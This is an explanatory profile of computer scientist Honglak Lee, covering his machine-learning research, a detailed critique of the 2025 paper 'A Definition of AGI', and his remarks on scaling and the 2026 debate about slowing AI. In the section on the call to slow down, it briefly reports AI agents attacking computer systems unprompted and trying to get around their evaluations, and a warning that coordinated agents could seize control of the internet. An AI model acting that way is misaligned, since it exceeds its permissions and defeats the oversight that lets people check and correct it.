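# Honglak Lee on Defining AGI, and LG AI Research's Approach

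## Honglak Lee's career and research

Honglak Lee (born 1977) is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. He is a professor at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor and chief scientist and co-head of LG AI Research, the South Korean conglomerate LG's central AI laboratory, which builds the EXAONE language models. In October 2025 he and 32 co-authors published "A Definition of AGI", which proposes a way to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general, human-level cognitive ability.

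Lee's views on AGI are interesting because he has two decades of research experience, but they are easy to misread. He runs a laboratory that serves a company's business, and the definition of AGI he signed has 33 signatories, so it may not match his own opinion.

### Career

Lee earned a double degree in physics and computer science at Seoul National University in 2003 and two master's degrees at Stanford in 2006, according to his University of Michigan homepage. He finished his Stanford doctorate in 2010 under Andrew Ng, who later helped found Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Lee joined the Michigan faculty the same year and later worked at Google Brain as a research scientist.

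LG (2020) launched LG AI Research on 7 December 2020. Lee took the new post of "Chief Scientist of AI", and Kyunghoon Bae, who had run an AI division at LG Sciencepark, became head. Sixteen LG companies took part, including LG Electronics, LG Display and LG Chem, and the group planned to spend about 200 billion won over three years (roughly 180 million US dollars at the time). Lee's task was to secure core technology and set the medium- and long-term technical strategy. The problems LG named were industrial, such as predicting battery life and finding candidate drugs, and the announcement did not mention AGI.

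Bae explained the reasoning in *Creating a playground where AI scientists' dreams unfold!*, an LG AI Research interview. LG's companies already did AI work, but each focused on its own products, and no one did the basic research. It also made more sense to share scarce researchers and expensive computing across the group. Bae wanted the laboratory to work on problems worth at least 10 billion won each.

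In July 2025 LG AI Research appointed Lee and Woohyung Lim as co-heads. According to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Appoints Lee Honglak and Lim Woohyung as New Co-Heads*, Lee recruits internationally and leads the American research organisation, which grew out of a centre in Ann Arbor, while Lim runs the institute's operations in Korea and the services that LG builds on EXAONE.

In 2013, the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* named Lee to "AI's 10 to Watch", a list it publishes every two years. Lee's University of Michigan biography also gives the honour that name. The list is a real distinction for promising newcomers, but it does not rank the field as a whole. Zeng (2013), in *AI's 10 to Watch*, introduced the ten as "young stars" who had all finished their doctorates within the previous five years and were still "relatively junior". LG's 2020 announcement wrongly said that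 the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, had chosen Lee as one of the world's top ten AI researchers, and the Asia Business Daily repeated the "top 10" description in 2025.

### Learning features without labels

ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists 191 publications on its page *Lee, Honglak*, so any short selection is incomplete. The order of names is a rough guide to Lee's part in each paper, because in this field the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it.

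Lee is the first author of the paper that best represents his early work. In unsupervised learning, a program finds patterns in raw data, whereas in supervised learning it learns to reproduce the correct answers that people have attached to each training example. One unsupervised method of the 2000s was the deep belief network, a stack of layers in which each layer models statistical patterns in the layer below. It worked on small images such as handwritten digits but scaled badly to photographs, because the network had to learn a separate detector for the same edge at every position in the picture.

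Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, removed that obstacle. Their building block links visible units *v* (the pixels) to hidden units *h* and gives every joint configuration a probability:

$$P(v,h) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-E(v,h)}, \qquad E(v,h) = -\sum_{i,j} v_i W_{ij} h_j - \sum_j b_j h_j - \sum_i c_i v_i$$

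Here *W* holds the connection weights, *b* and *c* are biases, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Training adjusts the weights and biases so that real images become probable, and each hidden unit becomes a detector for some recurring pattern as a result.

The paper made two changes to this scheme. First, all positions in the image share the same weights, so the network learns an edge detector once and applies it everywhere (this is the "convolutional" part). Second, the authors introduced what they called probabilistic max-pooling. They divided each layer of detectors into small blocks, say two by two, and allowed at most one detector per block to be on. If detector *i* receives a signal *I<sub>i</sub>* from below, it switches on with probability

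$$\frac{e^{I_i}}{1 + \sum_{k} e^{I_k}}$$

where the sum runs over the block and the 1 covers the case in which every detector stays off. The next layer receives only one unit per block, which is on when some detector in the block is on. Each layer is therefore smaller than the last and less sensitive to small shifts in the picture. Without the pooling, a three-layer network ran about ten times slower; without the shared weights, more than a hundred times slower.

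The authors trained the layers one at a time, freezing each before starting the next. On photographs of natural scenes, the first layer learned to detect edges at various angles, and the second corners and contours. They then trained two further layers on unlabelled pictures of faces. The lower one learned to detect parts of faces, and the upper one larger combinations of those parts. They also measured how well single features separated faces from cars and motorbikes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average feature scored 0.39 in the first layer, 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

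The pictures had no labels, but someone had chosen only pictures of faces. However, a network trained on a mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes also developed object-specific features in its third layer.

The features were also useful for ordinary recognition. A standard classifier that used the features learned from natural scenes, with 30 labelled examples per category, reached 65.4% accuracy on Caltech-101, a test with about a hundred kinds of object. This was close to the best methods built on a single type of hand-designed feature, though a system that combined many features did far better. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011) presented the work again in *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, a general magazine for computer scientists. Researchers have long since stopped using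 these networks, but companies training language models today still learn general features from unlabelled data first and add a little labelled data afterwards.

### Generating images from text

In one experiment, the 2009 team blacked out the left half of a face. The network's third layer detected the face from the right half and sent a signal back down that restored much of what the second layer was missing. This was possible because the network was a generative model. Such a model captures how the data as a whole are distributed, so it can fill in missing parts of an example or produce examples itself.

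Seven years later Lee was the last of six authors on a paper that used a newer kind of generative model to draw pictures from written descriptions. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, worked with a pair of neural networks. The generator *G* turns random noise *z* into an image. The discriminator *D* takes an image *x* and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. Training pulls the two in opposite directions on one quantity:

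$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to separate real images from generated ones, and the generator's weights to make the two harder to tell apart. This suits text-to-image generation because many different images fit a sentence like "this small bird has a short, pointy orange beak", and the method does not require the generator to reproduce any particular one.

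The researchers converted each caption into a list of numbers and fed it to both the generator and the discriminator. A discriminator can do well at first by rejecting unrealistic images without checking them against the caption, so they added real photographs with the wrong captions to the training data and trained the discriminator to reject those too. They also averaged the lists for pairs of captions, which gave the generator more descriptions to train on without any extra labelling.

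The generated images were 64 by 64 pixels. For bird species absent from the training data, the basic method got some colours right but the pictures did not look real, and the averaging trick made them plausible. Every variant produced good images of flowers. Everyday scenes with several objects looked encouraging from a distance but were incoherent up close, and people appeared as "human-like blobs". The evidence for image quality was mainly pictures that readers could judge by eye.

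### World models

Over the same years Lee worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to get more rewards. A "model-free" agent learns directly which actions bring rewards, while a "model-based" agent first learns a world model, which predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the agent's actions. The agent then uses this model to compare actions before taking any.

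*Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015) describes the predictive half of such a system. Lee was the third of five authors, all at Michigan. The network takes the recent frames of a video game and the player's next action, and outputs the next frame. One part compresses the frames into a list of features, a second multiplies those features by weights that depend on the action, and a third turns the result back into pixels. Small errors compound when a network makes predictions from its own output, so the team trained it to predict one step ahead, then three, then five. They used about 500,000 frames of training data for each game.

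The predictions stayed reasonable for between 30 and 500 steps, depending on the game. To test whether they were good enough to play on, the researchers fed predicted frames to DQN, DeepMind's game-playing program, in place of real ones. Scores fell, but in three of five games they remained well above random play even when DQN received a real frame only once every hundred steps.

The predictions also helped DQN explore. Instead of trying random actions, the program could try the action predicted to lead to the least familiar screen. In the game QBert, this raised the average score from 3,876 to 8,238. The model handled small objects and random events poorly. Bullets in Space Invaders cover so few pixels that missing them hardly affected the training error, and no network could predict enemies that enter from a random side. The model also predicted only images, not rewards, so an agent could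 not yet use it to plan a course of action.

PlaNet (Deep Planning Network) used a learned prediction model to plan. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) lists Lee as the sixth of seven authors, under Google Brain, and cites the Atari paper as an example of video prediction without planning. PlaNet compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts future latent states and rewards without generating images. Each prediction therefore takes so little computation that PlaNet can make thousands of them before every move.

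To choose a move, the agent samples 1,000 random sequences of twelve actions. It runs each one through the model, adds up the predicted rewards, and keeps the best 100. It then draws a new batch of sequences similar to those and repeats the process. After ten rounds, or about 10,000 simulated sequences, it performs only the first action of the resulting plan. When the next image arrives, it restarts the search from scratch.

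The latent state has a deterministic part, which carries memory from step to step, and a random part, which allows for more than one possible future. Without the random part, the agent failed to learn at all. The researchers suggest that the tasks look partly random to an agent that cannot see everything, and that the noise may also give its plans a margin of safety.

PlaNet was tested on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, with 64-by-64-pixel images as the only input. On most of the tasks, after 1,000 episodes of practice, it came close to D4PG, a leading model-free method that had practised for 100,000. It scored higher than D4PG on the running "cheetah" (662 points to 524) and much lower on spinning an object with a finger (700 to 985). On average it needed about 200 times fewer episodes to reach the same level. This is the main attraction of world models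 for robots, because every episode of practice takes time and wears down the hardware, though PlaNet was tested only in simulation.

### Reasoning and research agents

Some of this work has carried over to language models. *Self-imitation learning*, a 2018 paper by Oh, Guo, Singh and Lee, describes an agent that learns to repeat its own past successes. *VH-GPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language-model agents, cites it. Several of Lee's recent papers are also about language models.

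*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), by Muhammad Khalifa, Rishabh Agarwal and six others including Lee, is about checking a model's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a process reward model as one that scores every step of a chain of reasoning, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the finished answer. Training a process reward model normally requires many steps that someone has marked right or wrong. Khalifa and colleagues' verifier, ThinkPRM, writes out its own reasoning about each step before judging it, and needs far fewer marked steps.

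In one test, a language model extended several partial solutions to a mathematics problem at once and kept those that the verifier scored highest. Accuracy was about five percentage points higher with a 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM as the verifier than with a conventional one trained on at least ten times as many marked steps. ThinkPRM also led by 8% and 4.5% on two kinds of problem outside its training. Its results improved further with more computation, for example from combining four or eight separate checks of the same solution.

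Another paper, *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), lists Lee under both Michigan and LG and bears more directly on claims about the pace of AI. The researchers tested language-model agents on seven problems from machine-learning research competitions and scored the methods the agents proposed and built by how well those methods worked. The agents of early 2025 struggled. As in some earlier studies of automated research, Zhang and colleagues also had a language model rate how innovative each method was, but those ratings did not match the methods' performance.

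## The 2025 paper "A Definition of AGI"

Zhang and colleagues could score a research agent by how well its methods worked, but AGI has no comparable measure because people do not agree on what the term means. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Under the later "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine would qualify if it could enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

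*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the term a "constantly moving goalpost" because people change the criteria as specialised AI masters tasks that once seemed to need human intellect. The paper therefore pairs its definition with a test. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. The comparison is with one such adult, not the pooled expertise of all of them. The test gives an AGI Score from 0% to 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI.

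Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, is the first author. Lee is the fourth of 33 and is affiliated with the University of Michigan and LG AI Research. The paper does not list individual contributions, so readers cannot tell from it which parts Lee wrote or tested, or how strongly he holds any particular claim. The co-authors also do not speak for one another. When one of them, Adam Khoja, used the framework to make a forecast in Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), a note above the article identified the opinions as his own.

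### From human intelligence tests to ten domains

The authors took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from about a century of test results. The method behind it is factor analysis. Researchers give many people many different tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. They then model a person's score *x* on test *j* as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities *f*:

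$$x_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{jk} f_k + e_j$$

Each weight *λ* measures how much the test depends on one ability, and *e* covers whatever is specific to that test. For example, if scores on two vocabulary tests and a history quiz correlate strongly with one another, a single "knowledge" factor may explain most of the correlation.

CHC theory sorts these factors into three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities are related but don't always change together. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that the ability to reason about new problems peaks in early adulthood and then declines, while acquired knowledge holds steady or keeps growing into old age.

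Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10% each. They then graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, on tasks like these:

| Domain | Example task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6% | 10% |
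| Mathematics | Find the critical points of a function of two variables | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add an item to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a short story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4% | 4% |
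| Visual processing | Notice that an aeroplane in a picture lacks a wing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech recorded in a noisy place | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Close browser tabs one by one with a virtual mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An early version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* reported that figure. The difference comes from an addition error. The early version's summary table listed GPT-5's working memory score as 5%, but the detailed table for that domain added up to 4%.

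GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. "A Definition of AGI" calls this profile "jagged". Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, ten came from processing images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do at all when it was graded.

Many of the points depend on fixed thresholds, which can hide progress. To earn the four points for avoiding invented facts, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. GPT-5's rate was above 30%, according to Khoja and Hiscott, but a model with a rate of 6% would also earn no points. They also report that scores on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 70.8% for GPT-5. Humans average 88.9%. The AGI paper requires more than 80% on SPACE, among other tests, so GPT-5 received no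 points for visual reasoning.

### Memory and "capability contortions"

Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. The tester shows the system some material, lets it work on other things for what the authors call 48 hours' worth of experiences (a week's worth in some tasks), and then asks about the material in a new session. The system cannot use search or other external tools.

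Four of the ten points are for associations. The system has to link names to faces, voices or personal details (two points), follow a user's stated preferences without a reminder (one), and carry out a procedure when it hears the procedure's name (one). Three more are for remembering the gist of a 3,000-word story, the gist of a film, and the content and order of past conversations. The last three are for exact recall of a short text such as a phone number or limerick, a set of words or pictures, and a diagram. The system should recall at least 90% of a set of 10 to 20 words, and at least 90% of its answers should be correct. Many well-educated adults would fail that test after two days. "A Definition of AGI" does describe a 100% score as that of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, a higher bar than the wording of its definition suggests.

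The models scored zero because training fixes their weights, and nothing in later conversations changes them. Developers work around this by putting more text into the context window, the material that a model can process at once. An entire codebase can fit there, so the model appears to remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and do not scale to tasks that require weeks of accumulated material. They suggest instead a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights from experience.

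The other example in "A Definition of AGI" is a model that searches for an answer before replying. It makes fewer mistakes, but its own recall is no better. Search is also a poor substitute for a memory that grows with experience and includes private conversations.

*a bad definition of agi*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, raises the question of why "chain of thought" is not also a contortion, since a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. *A Definition of AGI* tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which allowed it to reason this way on some questions. The paper gives no general rule for telling a workaround from an ability. It is also inconsistent about search, which testers must switch off for commonsense questions but leave on for current affairs.

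The best defence of testing without tools is that a recall test with a search engine attached mostly measures the search engine. This is a good reason to switch tools off when looking for a model's weaknesses, but a weaker reason to do so in a definition, because people use the whole system. If an AI with excellent external notes did everything a well-educated adult can do, year after year, it would still score at most 90%, but it would seem odd to deny that it was AGI.

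### Adding up the scores

*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Yet the AGI Score is a sum, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for long-term memory storage. It still gets nine points towards its total, although it can't retain anything new between sessions.

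A geometric mean fits the engine comparison better. It multiplies the ten domain scores, each on a scale from 0% to 100%, and takes the tenth root:

$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_{10})^{1/10}$$

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so GPT-5 would score 0% instead of 57%, the same as GPT-4.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the sum and the geometric mean as two members of one family:

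$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as *p* approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean. Fourati averaged the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, using the early version of the scores that gave GPT-5 58%, and obtained 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. In support, Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the puzzles test a much narrower range of abilities.

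Stricter averages also have problems. Fourati had to replace zeros with a tiny positive number to make the formulas work, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. The geometric mean also overreacts to small changes near zero. Without any replacement, passing a single one-point memory task would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to about 49% and its plain sum from 57% to 58%, and neither change reflects the improvement well.

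The choice of weights has a more moderate effect. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score

$$\frac{2 \times (9 + 10 + 10) + 28}{130} \approx 66\%$$

If long-term memory storage counted double instead, the score would be 57 out of 110, or about 52%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and accept that this is one choice among many. They warn that the total "could be misleading". In their example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total.

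The choice of average doesn't change which systems count as AGI, because when every domain score is 100%, all of these averages are also 100%. The choice does matter for forecasts that use a lower threshold. Khoja's forecast is for a score above 95%, which a system could reach with only slightly more than half of the points for memory storage.

### Do the tests measure the right things?

CHC theory rests on correlations between people's abilities. Someone who is good at pattern puzzles tends to be good at much else, which is why psychologists find the puzzles so informative. Machines may not show the same correlations, so "A Definition of AGI" gives reasoning the same weight as every other domain, noting that reasoning's link with other abilities "does not necessarily hold for AI systems". The paper also recognises that companies may train models on material very similar to the tests, and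 advises graders to rephrase questions or write new ones. This guards against memorised answers, but it does not establish that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person.

Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles used in intelligence testing, show how poor vision can lower a model's reasoning score. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher when they receive the puzzles as text instead of pictures, which moves them from below most humans to above most. A low score on the picture version therefore reveals more about a model's vision than about its reasoning. "A Definition of AGI" gives two points for each version, and GPT-5 earned two of the four. Poor vision can also lower a model's working memory score, so the ten domains are less separate than the table suggests, and the paper acknowledges this overlap. Other tests have similar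 flaws. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the Stanford computer scientist Amelia Hardy compares AGI evaluations to IQ tests, which also face constant criticism.

CHC theory is disputed. "A Definition of AGI" calls it the most empirically validated model of human cognition, and its co-author Kevin McGrew, a psychologist, has written several standard accounts of the theory. The paper refers readers to two 2019 articles that discuss the theory's limitations, but does not answer the criticisms. The dispute may not matter much here, because the paper uses the theory mainly as a checklist. A rival theory might group the tasks differently and so change the total, but both models would still fail every memory-storage task.

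People also have to grade much of the test by hand. "A Definition of AGI" specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset and expects graders to use the best tests available at the time. It presents this as a strength because automatic tests usually cover an ability incompletely. But two graders can arrive at different totals, and the paper leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. Outsiders cannot repeat one part exactly because the two sets of Raven's puzzles it uses are private. The paper also acknowledges that its examples are in English and not culturally neutral, and suggests that others adapt them.

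A system could score 100% and still fail the coffee test, because "A Definition of AGI" leaves out movement and touch to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. It also leaves out economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but the paper points out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions.

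"A Definition of AGI" gives separate names to other kinds of advanced AI. "Replacement AI" performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. "Recursive AI" can carry out all AI research and development without human input, and so create much more advanced systems. "Superintelligence" far surpasses people in nearly every cognitive domain. Some of these could arrive before AGI. For example, an AI might automate AI research while still failing the tests of rhythm and musical judgement.

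### A rival measure and newer models

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills on unfamiliar tasks. He rejects performance as the measure, so a model gets no credit for what it already knows. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares this approach with the AGI paper's and with Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which rates systems by both performance and breadth. Aguilera Briones argues that the three approaches measure "three quantities" rather than giving competing estimates of one. More evidence about what AI can do will therefore not settle which definition is right.

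ARC-AGI-3 requires models to find their way through unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, both of which have since been replaced by newer models. *A Definition of AGI* gives only five of its 100 points to induction and adaptation, the two abilities it relates to Chollet's puzzles. A model could therefore score close to zero by Chollet's standard and up to 95% by the paper's. Chollet's test is better for finding out whether a model can learn something new, while the paper's ten-domain profile is better for locating a particular weakness.

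In October 2025, "A Definition of AGI" described a score of 100% as unlikely within the next year. That year has passed, but nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, the project's website still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so it doesn't measure the current state of AI.

Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough on the scale of the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. When AI Frontiers cross-posted their article, Khoja added a comment saying that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast, but he gave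 no new score.

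## What Lee has said about AGI, the pace of AI and its risks

Lee's clearest public remarks on AGI are about how researchers might reach it, whereas Khoja's forecast gives dates. He made them in a conversation with Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion who lost a match to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. The first of two parts, in LG AI Research's *AI Scientist & AI Victor*, covers AGI and regulation, and the second covers education and LG's goals.

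Neither part is dated. Both list Honglak Lee as co-head, a post he took in July 2025, and the numbering of LG's web posts suggests that they appeared by spring 2026. The conversation could therefore have come before or after "A Definition of AGI". The two men presumably spoke Korean, so the English quotations are probably LG's translations.

### Scaling and the hope of AGI

Lee Sedol asked how AI had developed since AlphaGo. Honglak Lee answered that new algorithms used to raise great expectations and then "hit a wall". He thinks the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is different because developers can convert almost any data into tokens (small units such as pieces of words) and the model keeps improving as they feed in more. The scaling law, he said, "is still advancing without apparent limits". He added, "We have hopes that this could lead us to AGI", and even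 to artificial superintelligence. He thinks these hopes are why large technology companies and governments invest so much.

This is weaker than a forecast because Lee spoke of hopes, gave no probability, and did not define AGI. "We" could mean LG or AI researchers in general.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It predicts a model's average error *L*, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. A common version is

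$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of weights in the model, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The error falls as *N* and *D* grow, but it never falls below *E*, because no model can predict text perfectly.

The formula has no point at which progress stops, so in that sense "without apparent limits" is fair. But each improvement requires more resources than the last. If *β* is 0.3, which is close to published estimates, halving the final term takes ten times as much data, and halving it again takes a hundred times the original amount. Lee's other claim, that performance rises "endlessly", is too strong. He also said developers can turn virtually all existing data into tokens, which implies a limit, since they will eventually need new sources of data.

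The law also predicts error, not abilities. Lower error usually comes with better test results, but the formula cannot be used to determine which level of error corresponds to AGI, or whether any does.

"A Definition of AGI", which Lee signed, is more cautious about this route. It treats long-term memory, continual learning (learning that goes on after training) and hallucination (inventing facts) as barriers. Scaling probably helps somewhat with hallucination, because a larger model trained on more text can learn more obscure facts. It helps much less with the other two, because the scaling law describes only what happens during training, and these models learn nothing afterwards.

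The AGI Scores fit this explanation, since GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at long-term memory storage. OpenAI also changed its training methods between the two models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scaling.

Lee's hope and the paper can both be right. Scaling may be necessary for AGI but not enough, and developers could add a memory module that keeps learning, as the paper proposes, and then scale up the whole system. Nothing Lee told Lee Sedol rules out such a module, but this reading is an inference. Lee did not mention memory in the conversation or say what, if anything, scaling would leave unsolved. He may also take the barriers less seriously than some of his 32 co-authors do.

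### Interactive AI

Lee's plans for LG AI Research support the first reading, because they involve much more than adding data. After his appointment as co-head, he described them in *Opening the Next Chapter with New Leadership*, an undated LG AI Research interview probably published in the second half of 2025. "I believe AI has now entered an era of full-fledged interaction," he said. Earlier systems mainly analysed information and answered questions, whereas what he calls "Interactive AI" acts on the world.

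He divides it into two branches. Agentic AI plans and carries out tasks on a computer. Physical AI works through robots, sensors, and laboratory or factory equipment.

Both need three technologies. The first is a world model "optimized for each domain", which learns how some part of the real world works well enough to predict it. The second is the ability to make decisions independently, by breaking a goal into smaller tasks and using the tools they require. The third is a software platform that fits these systems to a customer's own data and procedures.

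Lee uses "world model" more loosely in the interview than in his research, where PlaNet used its model to compare possible actions before choosing one. His examples in the interview include models that find patterns in business data over time. Such a model might predict next month's demand for a product but not how a price cut would change it. An agent that has to choose a price needs to predict how price affects demand.

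Lee had described both branches by August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a keynote at a symposium of Korean AI graduate schools, LG (2022) reported, he said he aimed to develop agents that perform well in any environment. His examples were robots that take over dangerous jobs and assistants that help with office work. He argued that AI trained on large amounts of human-labelled data could do simple, repetitive work but coped badly with the variety of the real world.

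He proposed solving this by training agents on complex tasks made up of simpler ones, so that they learn how the parts depend on one another. For example, a robot that has learned it must find a key before opening a locked door can use that knowledge in a building it has never seen. Lee expected such agents to make their own plans quickly in unfamiliar situations.

"Any environment" is close to the generality in most definitions of AGI. Lee's later statements focus more on specialised systems. In LG AI Research's *AI Scientist & AI Victor*, the second part of the conversation with Lee Sedol, Honglak Lee said the laboratory's "ultimate goal and ideal vision" was to excel at Expert AI, LG's name for AI that solves specialist problems. On 30 October 2025, in the same month as the AGI paper, he spoke on a panel at a business summit in Gyeongju, Korea. According to a machine-assisted translation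 in Asia Economy's *LG AI Research Institute* (2025), he said that LG was "not stopping at building general-purpose AI models" but was building them into its biotechnology, electronics and chemical businesses. The article does not report any remark about AGI.

He gave LG employees a similar message on 19 March 2026. LG AI Research's *LG AI Insight 2026 A Field Report* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the goal included expert systems and agents that work in industry, as well as competitive foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses).

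This is consistent with his hopes for AGI, since Lee can expect other companies to pursue general intelligence while his own laboratory works on batteries and drugs. But LG's programme would not necessarily raise an AGI Score. "A Definition of AGI" leaves out movement and touch, which Physical AI needs, and it bars external tools from its memory tests, although Lee's agents are supposed to use such tools.

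### The call to slow down

Lee's most recent remarks on the pace of AI came in September 2026, during an international argument about whether to slow it. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". 전자신문's *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026), a Korean newspaper column on whether a slowdown is necessary and feasible, summarises his reasons: AI was entering a stage in which it speeds up its own research and development, and AI agents had attacked computer systems without being told to or had tried to get around their evaluations.

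The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reports Amodei's more specific warning that a group of AI agents, directed by another AI, might be able to seize control of the whole internet within a year, and perhaps within six months. He suggested that leading companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic was already carrying out one part of his plan alone, but other parts needed coordination with the rest of the industry and governments.

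Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support on the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown or doubted it would work.

Lee responded two days after the essay at the LG AI Talk Concert, a company event in Seoul. He said he had not seen "any evidence that companies are really slowing down the pace of development" and that, if anything, they had accelerated their research and their use of computing power, "and I don't expect that to slow" (Nam, 2026, *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models*).

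Lee thought companies that release models were becoming "more cautious rather than publishing something every week" because of concerns about "model risks and cybersecurity attacks". He also understood that they were testing and reviewing models more carefully before release.

In the quoted remarks, Lee describes what companies do. He does not say whether they ought to slow down, and his words are consistent with either opinion. A subheading in Nam's article, which states that a research head "expresses doubts on Big Tech's call", is less clear than the article itself, which reports doubts about whether companies are heeding the call.

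Another report, *AI에 브레이크?* ("Brakes on AI?"; 서, 2026), names LG AI Research as the source of the prediction that competition in research would speed up. Its headline attributes to LG a quotation that means roughly "acceleration if anything, but no slowdown". The prediction matches Lee's remarks, and he may well have been the speaker, but the headline is poor evidence of his exact words.

No company could have changed its research plans in two days in a way that outsiders would notice, so the lack of a slowdown by 14 September is weak evidence about whether Amodei's call would succeed. Lee's expectation that research would not slow is more informative, though he gave no reasons for it in the quoted remarks. He was also describing other companies' internal testing as an outsider.

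Progress up to that point had been fast. The same Korean column reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 99.9% at its best setting on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.5 had scored below 1%. The column describes Astra as in effect the start of the AGI era. In his published remarks from the event, Lee does not address whether it was.

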